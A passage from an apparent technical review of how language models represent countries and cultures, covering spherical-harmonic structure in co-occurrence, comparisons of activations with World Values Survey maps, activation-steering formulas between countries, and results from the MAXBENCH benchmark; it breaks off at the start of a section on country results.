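c_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, from t = −1 to t = 1

Here t is the cosine of the angle between two points, and P_ℓ is the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ, so P_1(t) = t and P_2(t) = (3t² − 1)/2. Each component in block ℓ has an eigenvalue proportional to c_ℓ.

Storan and colleagues test this on activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) collected for 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky in *Sky sphere representation in language models*. The activations came from 25 prompts about proximity, such as "the closest constellation to X is", given to seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. A linear regression on the first eight principal components predicted each object's x, y and z coordinates on the celestial sphere after being trained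 without that object. For all but one model, the R² at the best layers peaked between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. For comparison, a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also ruled out a flat chart in these components. Such a chart would have to be cut open in one dimension, and that dimension explained none of the distances.

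In their reanalysis, Storan and colleagues also find the higher blocks. In five of the seven models, including Mistral Large 2, components of degree 1 come first, then degree 2, then degree 3. The blocks are not exactly 3 and 5 dimensions wide, partly because one leading component separates stars from constellations. The angle between two objects explains 49% of the variation in their similarity in Mistral and between 7% and 58% in the other models, so other causes account for much of the arrangement.

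The evidence that this geometry comes from text is weaker. Storan and colleagues searched 24 old astronomy books and selected the four in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with position in the sky. In those four, the leading three components matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. But selecting books this way already favours those with the first block. The second block is a better test because it wasn't directly selected for, and its match was only 0.39, compared with 0.27 after shuffling. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, co-occurrence showed no correlation with position, partly because many star names have other meanings.

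### Predictions for countries on a globe

No published study appears to have tested for these blocks among countries, so the shares of variance below are a prediction. Suppose countries are spread evenly over the globe and their normalised co-occurrence declines exponentially with the distance between them. Putting this kernel into the formula for c_ℓ gives the following shares.

| Distance at which the kernel falls to 37% | First 3 dimensions | Next 5 | Next 7 | All others |
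|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 km | 61% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| 6,400 km | 39% | 18% | 11% | 33% |
| 3,200 km | 21% | 17% | 12% | 50% |

Three dimensions hold most of the variation only in the first row. In the last row, half the variation lies outside the first 15 dimensions, even though only distance affects co-occurrence. A researcher who found so many components in real country means might wrongly conclude that the countries had little in common.

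Distant countries should also look almost equally far apart. With the 6,400 km kernel, doubling the distance between two countries from 10,000 km to 20,000 km increases the squared distance between their vectors by only 21%. Small amounts of noise could then scramble the order of distant countries. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues found only a weak match between real distances and distances in GPT-Neo.

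Measured between capitals, Australia is about 49 degrees of arc from Indonesia and 153 degrees from Britain. In the first block, the predicted cosine of its vector is 0.66 with Indonesia's and −0.89 with Britain's. Over all the blocks, with the 6,400 km kernel, the predicted cosines are 0.23 and −0.26. If a model's vectors for Australia and Britain are similar, something other than distance must be responsible.

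The second block could mislead researchers who try to name the components. One of its harmonics is 3 sin²(latitude) − 1, which is positive more than about 35 degrees from the equator and negative closer to it. It puts Canada, Norway and New Zealand on one side and Indonesia, Nigeria and Colombia on the other. This harmonic would appear even if co-occurrence depended only on distance, but it looks like an axis of wealth or cultural values. Before interpreting such an axis, a researcher should check whether it still predicts wealth or values among countries at similar latitudes.

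Real countries will blur the blocks because they are crowded together in some regions and absent from the oceans. Storan and colleagues correct for uneven spacing by giving less weight to objects in crowded parts of the sky, and the same correction would work for countries. Borders are a harder problem because a smooth function of location would need many high-degree components to separate neighbours that differ abruptly, such as two countries with unrelated languages. *Tessellating The Earth* (2026), which concerns networks that turn coordinates into vectors, notes that spherical harmonics perform poorly near sharp transitions.

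Whether the globe appears at all may depend on the prompt. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich used general prompts such as "in mythology, X represents", the sky nearly vanished from the first eight components. A prompt about a country's neighbours should therefore bring out the globe more strongly than one about its table manners.

### Why the map doesn't depend on sentences about two countries

An experiment with months suggests that text can produce a map of countries even though most countries rarely appear in the same sentence. Karkada and colleagues took the co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words on Wikipedia and reset every entry for a pair of months to the value expected by chance. The 1,000-dimensional word vectors calculated from the altered matrix still placed the months in the correct order around a circle.

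The information about the order of the months came from other words that appear near them. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", so the words that months share can determine their positions. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

The theory explains this with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that affects many words at once. Let t be the time of year that a passage concerns, and let each word i have its own peak season tᵢ. The probability of the word is then

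P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero. If words appear independently once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the gap between two words' peak seasons. Translation symmetry is now a consequence of the model rather than a separate assumption. The leading eigenvalues also grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the block of entries between months stays the same size. With enough seasonal words, deleting that block barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

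Karkada and colleagues suggest that the same argument applies to geography, but their deletion experiment covers only the months of the year. If it does, "Japan" and "Korea" could end up close together because both appear near words such as "typhoon", even if no sentence mentioned both.

*World Properties without World Models* provides some evidence that ordinary words carry information about location. In static word vectors, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places are closer to words tied to American universities and cities. Individual words correlate with a place's coordinates at up to 0.45. However, British spelling follows the history of the British Empire and the habits of editors, so a model could learn an east–west axis that reflects history as much as distance.

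### Languages, religions and parallelograms

Many differences between countries, such as official language or majority religion, are categories with no distance between them. Karkada and colleagues add such attributes to their model for seasonal words. Each word has a value a of +1 or −1, and two words i and j co-occur more often by a factor of 1 + s when their values match and less often by a factor of 1 − s when they differ. This factor multiplies the effect of distance. Because Mᵢⱼ is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, the two effects add up:

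Mᵢⱼ ≈ C(dᵢⱼ) + βaᵢaⱼ + constant, where β = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]

If every combination of location and attribute is equally common, the attribute gets its own direction, perpendicular to all the waves. Changing the attribute then moves a word by the same step, whatever its location. Combining two locations with two values of the attribute gives four points that form a parallelogram, the structure behind analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen".

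An attribute with a modest effect on co-occurrence can have a larger eigenvalue than any geographic component. Suppose that there are two official languages, each used by half of the K countries, and that sharing a language multiplies co-occurrence by 1.2 while having different languages multiplies it by 0.8. The language direction then has an eigenvalue of about 0.20K. With the 6,400 km kernel, each of the three leading geographic components has an eigenvalue of 0.096K, even though distance changes co-occurrence by a factor of up to 2.6 and language by a factor of only 1.5. The language eigenvalue is larger because the whole effect of language lies in one direction, while the effect of distance is spread over many.

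Languages and religions cluster by region, so their directions would partly overlap with the geographic ones. Four neighbouring countries in West Africa can be used to separate language from location. From west to east, they are Ghana, Togo, Benin and Nigeria. The official language is English in Ghana and Nigeria, and French in Togo and Benin. The step from Togo to Ghana goes west and the step from Benin to Nigeria goes east, but both go from French to English. If the two steps point in similar directions in activation space, location cannot be the reason.

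### Uneven coverage, wars, trade and empires

M partly corrects for uneven coverage. If a country appears twice as often in every context, Pᵢ and Pᵢⱼ both double, so M stays the same. Rarely mentioned countries still have noisier entries because their counts are small.

A country that writers mention alongside every other country breaks the symmetry. Suppose that this raises all of the United States' entries with other countries by the same amount h but leaves its entry with itself unchanged. Centring removes most of the effect, but the remainder reduces the squared length of the United States' vector by about 2h, which would place the country closer to the centre of the map. This could contribute to the small shift that Arif and colleagues measured when they named the United States in a prompt.

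Texts about wars often mention distant countries together. Karkada and colleagues found that years form a smooth curve with kinks at the two world wars, because so many Wikipedia articles cover those wars. For countries, the effect depends on how many pairs are involved. With 75 countries and the 6,400 km kernel, each leading geographic component has an eigenvalue of about 7.2. Adding 0.5 to the entry for one pair, such as the United States and Vietnam, changes no eigenvalue by more than 0.5. Adding 0.5 to every pair among 20 former colonies of one empire produces a new direction with an eigenvalue of about 7, roughly as large as a leading geographic component. A single war should therefore move two countries only slightly closer, but a shared colonial history could add a new axis.

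Trade falls between these cases. Countries generally trade more with their neighbours, so text about trade should mostly reinforce the map. But large economies also trade heavily across oceans, which would make distant countries such as Australia and China co-occur more often.

The theory is also better supported for word vectors than for language models. Its proofs cover fixed vectors, whereas a language model's activations change with context. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word "May" alone, its activation lay off the circle of months because the word has another meaning. The activation moved onto the circle once the prompt made clear that "May" was a month. A country name's activation could shift in the same way, towards those of its neighbours in a text about borders and towards that of its former colonial power in a text about law.

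Researchers could measure how far countries depart from the distance assumption. Storan and colleagues group pairs of objects by the angle between them and calculate how much of the variation in similarity the groups explain. Applying this method to the 75 countries in CultureLens would show how well distance explains their arrangement. Adding shared languages and colonial ties would show how much more those factors explain.

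## Agreement with cultural value surveys

Australia is geographically much closer to Indonesia than to Britain. If a model still represents Australia and Britain as similar, one possible reason is that people in the two countries hold similar values. Researchers can test this with value surveys. Most comparisons with these surveys use models' answers, but Arif and colleagues also compare survey results with the distances between countries' representations inside three models.

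### How ten questions become two axes

The Inglehart–Welzel map is a common summary of the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, obedience and family, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the map to place language models on it.

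The map uses ten survey items. Eight are single questions: how happy respondents are, whether they trust other people, whether they think more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, and how justifiable they find homosexuality and abortion (asked separately). The other two are indices, one based on which national goals respondents choose as most important and the other on which qualities they want children to learn, such as independence or obedience.

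Tao and colleagues took 393,536 sets of answers from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, standardised each item and applied PCA to the individual answers. They kept two components and applied varimax, a method that rotates the axes so that each item depends mostly on one of them. They then rescaled each person's two scores with the survey association's formulas:

self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

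secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average over its respondents, taken first within each survey year and then across years. The map covers 107 countries and territories.

Other analysts could have drawn the map differently. Inglehart and Welzel selected the ten items from a much longer questionnaire, and a different ten might produce different axes. The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in individuals' answers to the ten items. The share is probably higher for countries, because personal differences largely cancel out in national averages. Rotating the axes within their plane doesn't change how well they fit the answers, so the names of the axes apply only to the varimax rotation. The rescaling also stretches one axis 12% more than the other, which slightly changes the distances between countries.

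Later studies use the same items but calculate map positions differently. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* replaces the PCA with a plain average of the standardised items for each axis. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, apply PCA to the averages of 88 countries instead of to individuals. This divides each answer by the spread between countries, which is narrower than the spread between people, so the same answer is placed further from the centre. The three papers' map units are therefore not equivalent.

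The choice of index can change how a country appears to move over time. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* shows Vietnam reversing direction on the ten-item map between survey waves. On two alternative indices that Welzel built for similar values, Vietnam's path is almost perfectly straight.

### Where models land when they answer the survey

Tao and colleagues told five versions of OpenAI's GPT to answer the ten questions as an average human being. They converted the answers to map positions using the weights from the human data. GPT-4o landed 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, while the older GPT-4 was closest to Australia. CultureLens, the benchmark by Arif and colleagues, points more clearly to the United States as the default, but it tests advice about social situations. A model may well follow American office etiquette in its advice and still answer value surveys as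 a Finn would.

The researchers then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, rather than as an average human. For GPT-4o, this cut the average distance from the real national position from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Overall, naming the country reduced the distance in 71% of cases.

More recent models do better. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* tests four of them on 40 countries: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5. It prompts them to estimate how answers would be distributed across a country's population, which suits a comparison with national averages better than one imagined person's answer. The average error is 0.15 to 0.24 when the prompt names the country and 0.49 to 0.62 when it doesn't. Placing every country at the centre of the map would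 give an error of about 0.40, so the models' estimates reflect a good deal of the differences between countries. The average error by country ranges from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are also among the five countries with the largest errors.

The models are less reliable at estimating change over time. Ten of the countries moved steadily in one direction between about 1999 and 2023, and the typical model estimate covered only 45% to 68% of that movement. Six countries reversed direction, and the models reproduced both the sharp turn and at least half of the movement around it in only 4 of the 24 combinations of country and model. Telling the models the year of the latest survey barely affected their accuracy for that survey.

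The study also reports that the models' picture of a country is 4.5 to 7 years out of date on average. The researchers calculated this lag by finding the survey wave closest to each model's answer and counting the years from that wave to the latest one. The lag can't be negative, so random errors also increase it. Picking a wave at random for each country would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves, not far above the 0.67 to 0.97 waves the study found. Averaged over countries, the latest wave fits every model best, which is better evidence that the models' picture is mostly recent.

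Nguyen and Ahmad question whether a model's answers are stable enough to give it a position at all. They test twelve models, nine of them small open ones, without naming a country. For each model and question, they calculate a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when only the random seed changes, σ_prompt is the spread over 30 wordings of the instruction, and σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of the twelve models. The ratio exceeds 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the instruction from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map. Llama-3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality and abortion under every wording, so it has no position on the map.

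These results are a good reason to distrust precise statements about which country a model resembles by default. They are weaker evidence about how well a model tells countries apart, because σ_culture measures differences between models rather than between countries. A model could fail this test on every question and still give consistently different answers for Japan and Nigeria. Testing whether a model distinguishes countries would require the same calculation with country names in the prompts and the spread between countries in the denominator.

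### From answers to activations

A map of a model's answers takes its two axes from the survey map, so even random answers would have a position on it. Correct positions therefore can't show that the model itself uses these axes. It might have learned separate facts about each country, such as how religious Jordan is, and represent the countries as unrelated points. A map of activations starts from the model's country vectors, without fixing their arrangement in advance. If survey values explain that arrangement, the model has shared directions along which a researcher might steer it.

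Activations can also contain information that a model's answers do not reveal. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested this in *Revealing economic facts*, using economic statistics for regions and companies. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and trained a linear regression on the activations at the last token. For American counties, they tested the regression on states missing from its training data. Its estimates usually ranked places more accurately than the model's written answers. The written answers matched or beat it on familiar statistics such as population, but were much worse on obscure ones such as the share of mortgages in arrears. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, which learned from labelled examples, but the regression could only use information that was already in the activations.

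Researchers can also read a model's activations when it refuses to answer survey questions. Llama-3.1-8B does not appear on Nguyen and Ahmad's map of answers, but it is one of the three models whose activations Arif and colleagues compare with the survey.

### Survey distances and distances inside the models

Arif and colleagues make this comparison for the 43 CultureLens countries with data from the latest wave of the World Values Survey. Each country's profile has 35 numbers, of which 33 are average answers to questions about family, religion, authority, trust, tolerance, gender roles and politics, and two are its coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They standardise the numbers and calculate the cosine distance between every pair of profiles, which gives 903 distances. They do the same with the centred country vectors from each model, then calculate the rank correlation between the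 two sets of distances.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation at the layer chosen in advance | 0.34 (layer 16) | 0.28 (layer 26) | 0.52 (layer 36) |
| The same after removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Highest correlation at any sampled layer | 0.51 (layer 8) | 0.53 (layer 40) | 0.54 (layer 26) |
| The same after removing geography | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

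To test whether chance could explain the correlations, the researchers shuffled the country labels 2,000 times. The p-value is 0.0005 in every model, the lowest that this number of shuffles allows, so chance is a poor explanation.

Squaring the correlations shows that each ranking accounts for 12% of the variation in the other for Llama, 8% for Gemma and 27% for Qwen. The correlations can also be used to estimate how often the model and the survey agree on which of two randomly chosen pairs of countries is closer together, such as Japan and South Korea or Brazil and Egypt. If the two sets of distances have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution, they agree about 62% of the time for Llama, 59% for Gemma and 68% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

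The differences between the models come mostly from the choice of layer. At their best layers, all three correlate with the survey at slightly above 0.5. These maxima are somewhat inflated because they were picked from many layers, and they still leave about 70% of the variation unexplained.

Some of that gap may come from the comparison itself. The CultureLens situations concern everyday customs, while the survey covers topics such as religion and trust. People in two countries can have similar views on religion and still differ on when to open a present. The profile also gives equal weight to all 35 numbers, while people may give some differences more weight than others when they judge which countries are culturally close.

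The models agree with each other far more than with the survey. Across all 2,775 pairs of the 75 countries, the distances in Llama and Qwen correlate at 0.86, and the distances in Gemma correlate with those in each of the other two models at 0.70. Arif and colleagues suggest that the models agree because of how their training texts describe countries. But all three models also received the same situations as input, which could by itself produce much of the agreement.

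The situations could influence the survey result too, because they differ from country to country. If two religious countries both have many situations about elders and prayer, their means will be close even if the country's name has no effect. When prompts also state a norm, the distances between countries in Llama hardly change, with a correlation of 0.95 for true norms and 0.96 for false ones. Arif and colleagues conclude that the model retains its representation of each country. However, each country's situations are the same with or without a norm, so they could also explain why the distances hardly change.

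Arif and colleagues already have the data for a direct check. They recorded activations for every situation without a country, so they could calculate the 43 means from those activations and compare them with the survey. Any correlation would have to come from the situations, since no country was given. They could also compare the survey with the distances between the countries' mean shifts, which they calculate only to study how models resist false norms.

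### Geography, wealth, religion, language and amount of text

Countries with similar values often have other things in common. Australia and Britain share a language, high incomes and a Christian heritage, and English-language texts discuss both of them at length. Any of these could make their vectors similar.

Arif and colleagues control only for geography, using the distance between two countries' centres, whether they are in different world regions, and whether they are in different subregions. Distance correlates with the survey at only 0.25, and being in different regions at 0.28. Controlling for all three measures lowers the models' correlations with the survey by 0.05 to 0.09 at the layers chosen in advance. Most of the agreement with the survey therefore doesn't come from geography, but other factors could still explain it.

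| Factor | Possible measure for two countries | How it could bring country vectors together |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Gap in the logarithm of income per person | Texts about rich countries may share topics such as offices and appointments |
| Religion | Difference in the shares of the population in each religion | Texts may mention the same festivals and food rules |
| Language | Whether they share an official language or a language family | The same writers may discuss both countries in similar words |
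| Amount of text | Gap in the logarithm of the number of mentions in a large corpus | The model may fill gaps about little-known countries with generic content |

Wealth is a plausible candidate because models represent it. Buckmann and colleagues' data include GDP per person and income for regions in Europe and the United States. But they studied regions within countries, and an accurate regression doesn't show how much wealth affects the distances between countries.

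A partial correlation measures how much agreement remains after removing a factor. Let D be the distance between two countries in the model, W their distance in the survey and E their gap in wealth, all as ranks. For one factor, the formula is

r(D, W | E) = [r(D, W) − r(D, E) × r(W, E)] / √([1 − r(D, E)²] × [1 − r(W, E)²])

If the wealth gap between countries correlates at 0.3 with both the model's distances and the survey's, controlling for it would lower Llama's correlation from 0.34 to 0.27 and Qwen's from 0.52 to 0.47. If the wealth gap correlates at 0.5 with both, Llama's would fall to 0.12, Gemma's to 0.04 and Qwen's to 0.36. Wealth alone could therefore explain most of the result in Llama and Gemma at these layers. Nobody appears to have published the correlations needed to rule this out.

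The full test would predict the ranks of D from geography, wealth, religion, language and amount of text together, do the same for W, and correlate the residuals. Shuffling the country labels would then show whether the remaining correlation is larger than chance. Leaving out one factor at a time would show how much each contributes. Factors that usually occur together would be hard to separate with only 43 countries, even though these form 903 pairs.

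The result would also be hard to interpret, because some of these factors are closely tied to values. One of the ten map items is the importance of God, so controlling for religion removes part of what the survey measures. Controlling for wealth could have a similar effect, because economic development may be a cause of the values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* describes research in which modernisation moved many societies towards secular and self-expression values. A low partial correlation would therefore not prove that a model's arrangement of countries is unrelated to their values. A high one would be more informative, because it would mean that the model groups countries with similar values even when they differ in income, religion and language.

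### Axes of ethics and of word meaning

Two other studies find low-dimensional structure in models that might look like a map of cultures. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) look for a direction that separates right from wrong. They train a logistic regression on the activations for short descriptions of good and bad deeds, labelled by English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and use its weights as an "ethics vector". In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, this vector classifies 82% of new descriptions correctly.

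Ramezani and Xu then ask the models whether behaviour in situations from 75 countries is socially acceptable, and measure the cosine between the ethics vector and the activation at the end of each question. In the instruction-tuned Llama-2-13B, this cosine has a correlation of −0.55 with the tendency to reject customs that are in fact acceptable, and 0.59 with the tendency to approve of behaviour that is in fact unacceptable. They conclude that the model's idea of right and wrong interferes with its judgement of other cultures. But the activation at the end of a yes-or-no question already reflects the answer the model is about to give, so we should expect a direction for good and bad to correlate with that answer.

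Whatever causes the correlation, the ethics vector gives each custom a single score for how good the model rates it. Two countries with entirely different customs could therefore have the same average score. Ramezani and Xu do not calculate country vectors or the distances between them.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) studies 301 words on 28 scales, such as kind to cruel and foolish to wise. It uses the embedding matrix, the table of fixed vectors that a model assigns to tokens before any processing. For each scale, the paper averages the differences between ten pairs of antonyms to get a direction, then measures how closely each word's vector aligns with that direction. In Google's Gemma 3 models, these measurements have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with Americans' ratings, depending on the scale. PCA then reduces the 28 scales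 to three components that keep 40% to 55% of the variance. The components resemble three factors from psychology, which are evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

These percentages describe the variation along the 28 chosen scales, not in the whole embedding matrix. Similarly, the 39% for the Inglehart–Welzel map covers only the variation in ten chosen survey items. The points in the analysis are individual words, and their embeddings don't yet reflect any context about a country. The three factors describe how people judge things in general, so they don't show which countries are alike.

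Evaluation could still affect a map of countries. If a model associates the customs of some countries more strongly with kindness or respectability, the country vectors will spread out along an evaluation direction, from good to bad. Because the labels for good and bad come mostly from Western English speakers, this direction might line up with self-expression values and raise the correlation with the survey. A researcher could check this by estimating the evaluation direction from antonyms at the same layer as the country vectors, removing it from those vectors and repeating the comparison.

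## Steering from any culture to any other

Removing a direction from country vectors tests what they contain, while adding the vectors to a model's activations as it writes tests whether they affect its answers. A set of country means provides a vector from every country to every other, which a single contrast pair can't. Published experiments have tested only a small share of these vectors.

### Formulas for moving an activation

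Let h be the current activation, mₛ the mean of the source country, mₜ the mean of the target country and m̄ the average of all the means. The worked example used invented means of (7, 4) for Japan, (7, 2) for South Korea and (1, 3) for the United States, so m̄ is (5, 3). Suppose a third coordinate, for the subject of the text, lies outside the country subspace and is 0 in all the means. A text set in the United States has the activation (1.5, 3.5, 6). The table shows where four methods move this activation when the target is Japan and the steering strength α is 1.

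| Method | Formula | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Add the target's centred vector | h + α(mₜ − m̄) | (3.5, 4.5, 6) |
| Add target minus source | h + α(mₜ − mₛ) | (7.5, 4.5, 6) |
| Replace the part inside the country subspace | h + αP(mₜ − h) | (7, 4, 6) |
| Replace the whole activation | (1 − α)h + αmₜ | (7, 4, 0) |

Adding the target's vector leaves the American part in place, so the result lies between the two countries. Increasing α doesn't solve this. Starting from the American mean, α = 3 gives the right horizontal coordinate, 7, but the vertical coordinate is 6 instead of 4, which is far past Japan on the axis that separates it from South Korea.

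Adding the target culture's vector minus the source culture's removes the American part, but the researcher has to know the source culture. The method also keeps the (0.5, 0.5) by which this text differs from the average American one. This is useful if the difference reflects, say, a setting in Texas, but if the text was already partly Japanese, the result overshoots the target.

The third method uses P, the projection onto the country subspace. It doesn't need a specified source culture, because the activation already encodes it, and it preserves the text's subject. However, it overwrites everything else in those directions. If the mean for Russia contains the topic of sanctions, the replacement adds that topic and deletes whatever the text had in its place. Replacing the whole activation deletes the subject too, so in practice α has to stay below 1.

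Survey axes offer a fifth method:

h′ = h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂

Here w₁ is a direction from traditional to secular-rational values, and w₂ is a direction from survival to self-expression values. A researcher can take a₁ and a₂ from the gap between two countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, without needing activations for either country. The method can only change values, so two countries at the same point on the map are the same target even if their food and holidays differ.

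### 75 means and 5,550 transfers

Subtracting the starting country's mean from the target country's mean gives a vector for steering from one to the other. With 75 countries, this produces 75 × 74 = 5,550 vectors, one for each ordered pair. Extracting them from contrast pairs instead would require a separate data set for each of the 2,775 unordered pairs of countries. The vectors computed from the means are also consistent with each other, so the vector from Japan to Brazil plus the vector from Brazil to Nigeria equals the vector from Japan to Nigeria.

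This relies on an assumption about how the model combines countries with situations. In the earlier decomposition, an activation was the sum of a part for the situation, a common shift from naming any country, a remainder u for the particular country and an effect e specific to the combination. For the same situation r in two countries, the first two parts cancel:

h(r, t) − h(r, s) = uₜ − uₛ + e(r, t) − e(r, s)

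The difference between country means gives only uₜ − uₛ. This is the right transfer for every situation if the combination effects are small, but they may not be. Changing the country from Brazil to Japan matters a lot when a guest arrives at someone's front door and very little when a passenger buys a train ticket, yet steering adds the same vector in both cases. The layers after the intervention must also respond to the vector in the same way, whatever activation it is added to.

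Testing the first part of the assumption takes little compute because it requires no generated text. A researcher could place 100 situations in each of the 75 countries and record the 7,500 activations, which is fewer than the number of scenarios in CultureLens. Each of the 5,550 transfers from one country to another would then give 100 predicted activations, for a total of 555,000 predictions to check against the recorded values. The means should come from a different set of situations.

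Passing this test would not show that countries share any axes. If the countries formed a regular simplex, with every pair equally far apart, subtracting one country's position from another's would still give a vector that steers a model between them. Shared axes matter when the researcher has no texts for the target country. Its survey scores or its neighbours might then be enough to estimate its position, which could not be estimated this way in a simplex.

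### What lies halfway between two countries

Setting α to 0.5 in the second formula moves an activation halfway from one country to the other. The meaning of that point depends on how the countries are arranged in activation space.

If countries lie on a flat sheet, the midpoint of two countries is an ordinary position with intermediate values, and a third country may be there. On a globe, the midpoint lies under the surface. In a simplex of 75 countries, the midpoint of Japan and Brazil is 0.5 of an edge from each of them and 0.87 from every other country. Its vector from the common centre is only 70% as long as a country's, so the model may write more generically about "a country". In a tree, the result depends on the pair. The midpoint of Japan and South Korea keeps the whole step to East Asia and would represent the region sensibly, while the midpoint of Japan and Canada keeps only half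 of each regional step.

In the final layer, the effect of the midpoint on the model's output can be calculated exactly, apart from a rescaling that most models apply just before that layer. Each word's score is a linear function of the activation, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Averaging two activations is therefore equivalent to multiplying each word's two probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The following probabilities for a greeting are invented.

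| Next word | Japan | Brazil | Midpoint | Half the answers from each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bow | 90% | 1% | 28% | 45.5% |
| handshake | 9% | 29% | 47% | 19% |
| hug | 1% | 70% | 25% | 35.5% |

The midpoint tends to produce the handshake, which is acceptable in both countries but is not the most likely greeting in either. This differs from a population in which half the people follow each custom. Sampling some answers with each vector therefore represents a mixed community better than averaging the vectors.

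This calculation no longer applies in the middle layers, where most researchers steer, because the rest of the network is non-linear. As α rises, the answer could change gradually from Japanese to Brazilian, or it could stay Japanese up to some threshold and then switch. Researchers could find out by raising α in small steps for many pairs of countries, but no published study appears to have done so between two named countries.

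Days of the week are a limited comparison for cultures because they form a loop, so a researcher can move along the curve instead of cutting across it. Even with such an obvious curve, following it doesn't always help. In tests by Appapogu and colleagues on Gemma-3-27B, points on a curve fitted through all seven days scored 1.93 out of 2, while points from flat subspaces scored at most 1.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, points on the curve did worse, scoring 1.71 against 1.81.

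### Testing a whole category with MAXBENCH

Those tests come from MAXBENCH, which measures whether a representation of a category covers all its members and nothing else. The benchmark compares ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Five produce affine subspaces, using pairwise differences between means, two kinds of probe, PCA and factor analysis. Two produce a single direction, one by subtracting the average for unrelated texts and one by training. The other three use the best-matching features of a sparse autoencoder, one component from a collection of local factor models, or a fitted curve for ordered concepts.

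Appapogu and colleagues do not steer towards a chosen country. They draw random points from the representation:

s = Lz + b

The columns of L are the directions, b is the offset and z holds random Gaussian numbers. The researchers scale these numbers so that as many samples as possible have the length of a normal activation. They then mix each sample into the activation:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

The steering strength α falls exponentially as the answer continues, so the sample mainly influences the opening. During steering, the model answers an ordinary request from AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions. Five test requests with 30 samples each give 150 outputs per representation.

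Another language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, gives every output three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, being fluent and following the request. The concept score measures exclusivity. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measures coverage by adding up how evenly the outputs spread over individual members, such as Kenya and Peru, and over categories, such as continents. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four scores, so high scores can't make up for a very low one.

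A perfect diversity score is 2, but a method that named each of the benchmark's 30 countries equally often would score only about 1.60. It would get log 30/log 150 = 0.68 for its spread over countries, because the formula is scaled for 150 countries, and log 6/log 7 = 0.92 for its spread over categories, because the formula also counts a seventh category, "other".

The next table gives the overall scores, averaged over the six concepts.

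| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Pairwise differences, affine | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Local factor model | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Single difference of means | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Single trained direction | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
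| Random directions around the offset | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

The affine subspaces outperform the single directions in all four models, though only narrowly in Llama. The affine methods' scores differ by at most 0.10 within a model, so the choice between them hardly matters. Prompting, which tells the model to make the concept the central subject and gives three examples, scores highest in every model except the smallest. In the three larger models, however, outputs steered with pairwise differences are spread more evenly over categories than prompted ones, with scores of 0.75 to 0.81 compared with 0.62 to 0.67. The prompted outputs still name a wider range of individual members.

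Much of the affine methods' advantage comes from the offset. Moving it to the origin lowers the scores in all four models. In Gemma-3-1B, random directions around the right offset score almost as well as the affine methods. They fail in the other three models, so the directions clearly matter there too.

The result for the offset may partly come from how the intervention works. Mixing in a sample replaces part of the activation, and a sample centred on the origin lacks whatever all normal activations have in common. Testing an offset calculated from unrelated text would separate this effect from anything specific to the concept, but the researchers leave other offsets to future work. The offset for countries also comes from positions where the model is about to name a country, so sampling around it may simply make the model name one. In a transfer between two countries the offset cancels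 out, so these results provide little evidence about whether such a transfer would work.

### The results for countries

The paper shows the scores for countries only as curves, but it has a table of the average number of unseen countries that the steered outputs mention. In each of ten rounds, the researchers withheld either a whole continent or a random selection of countries before extracting the representation.

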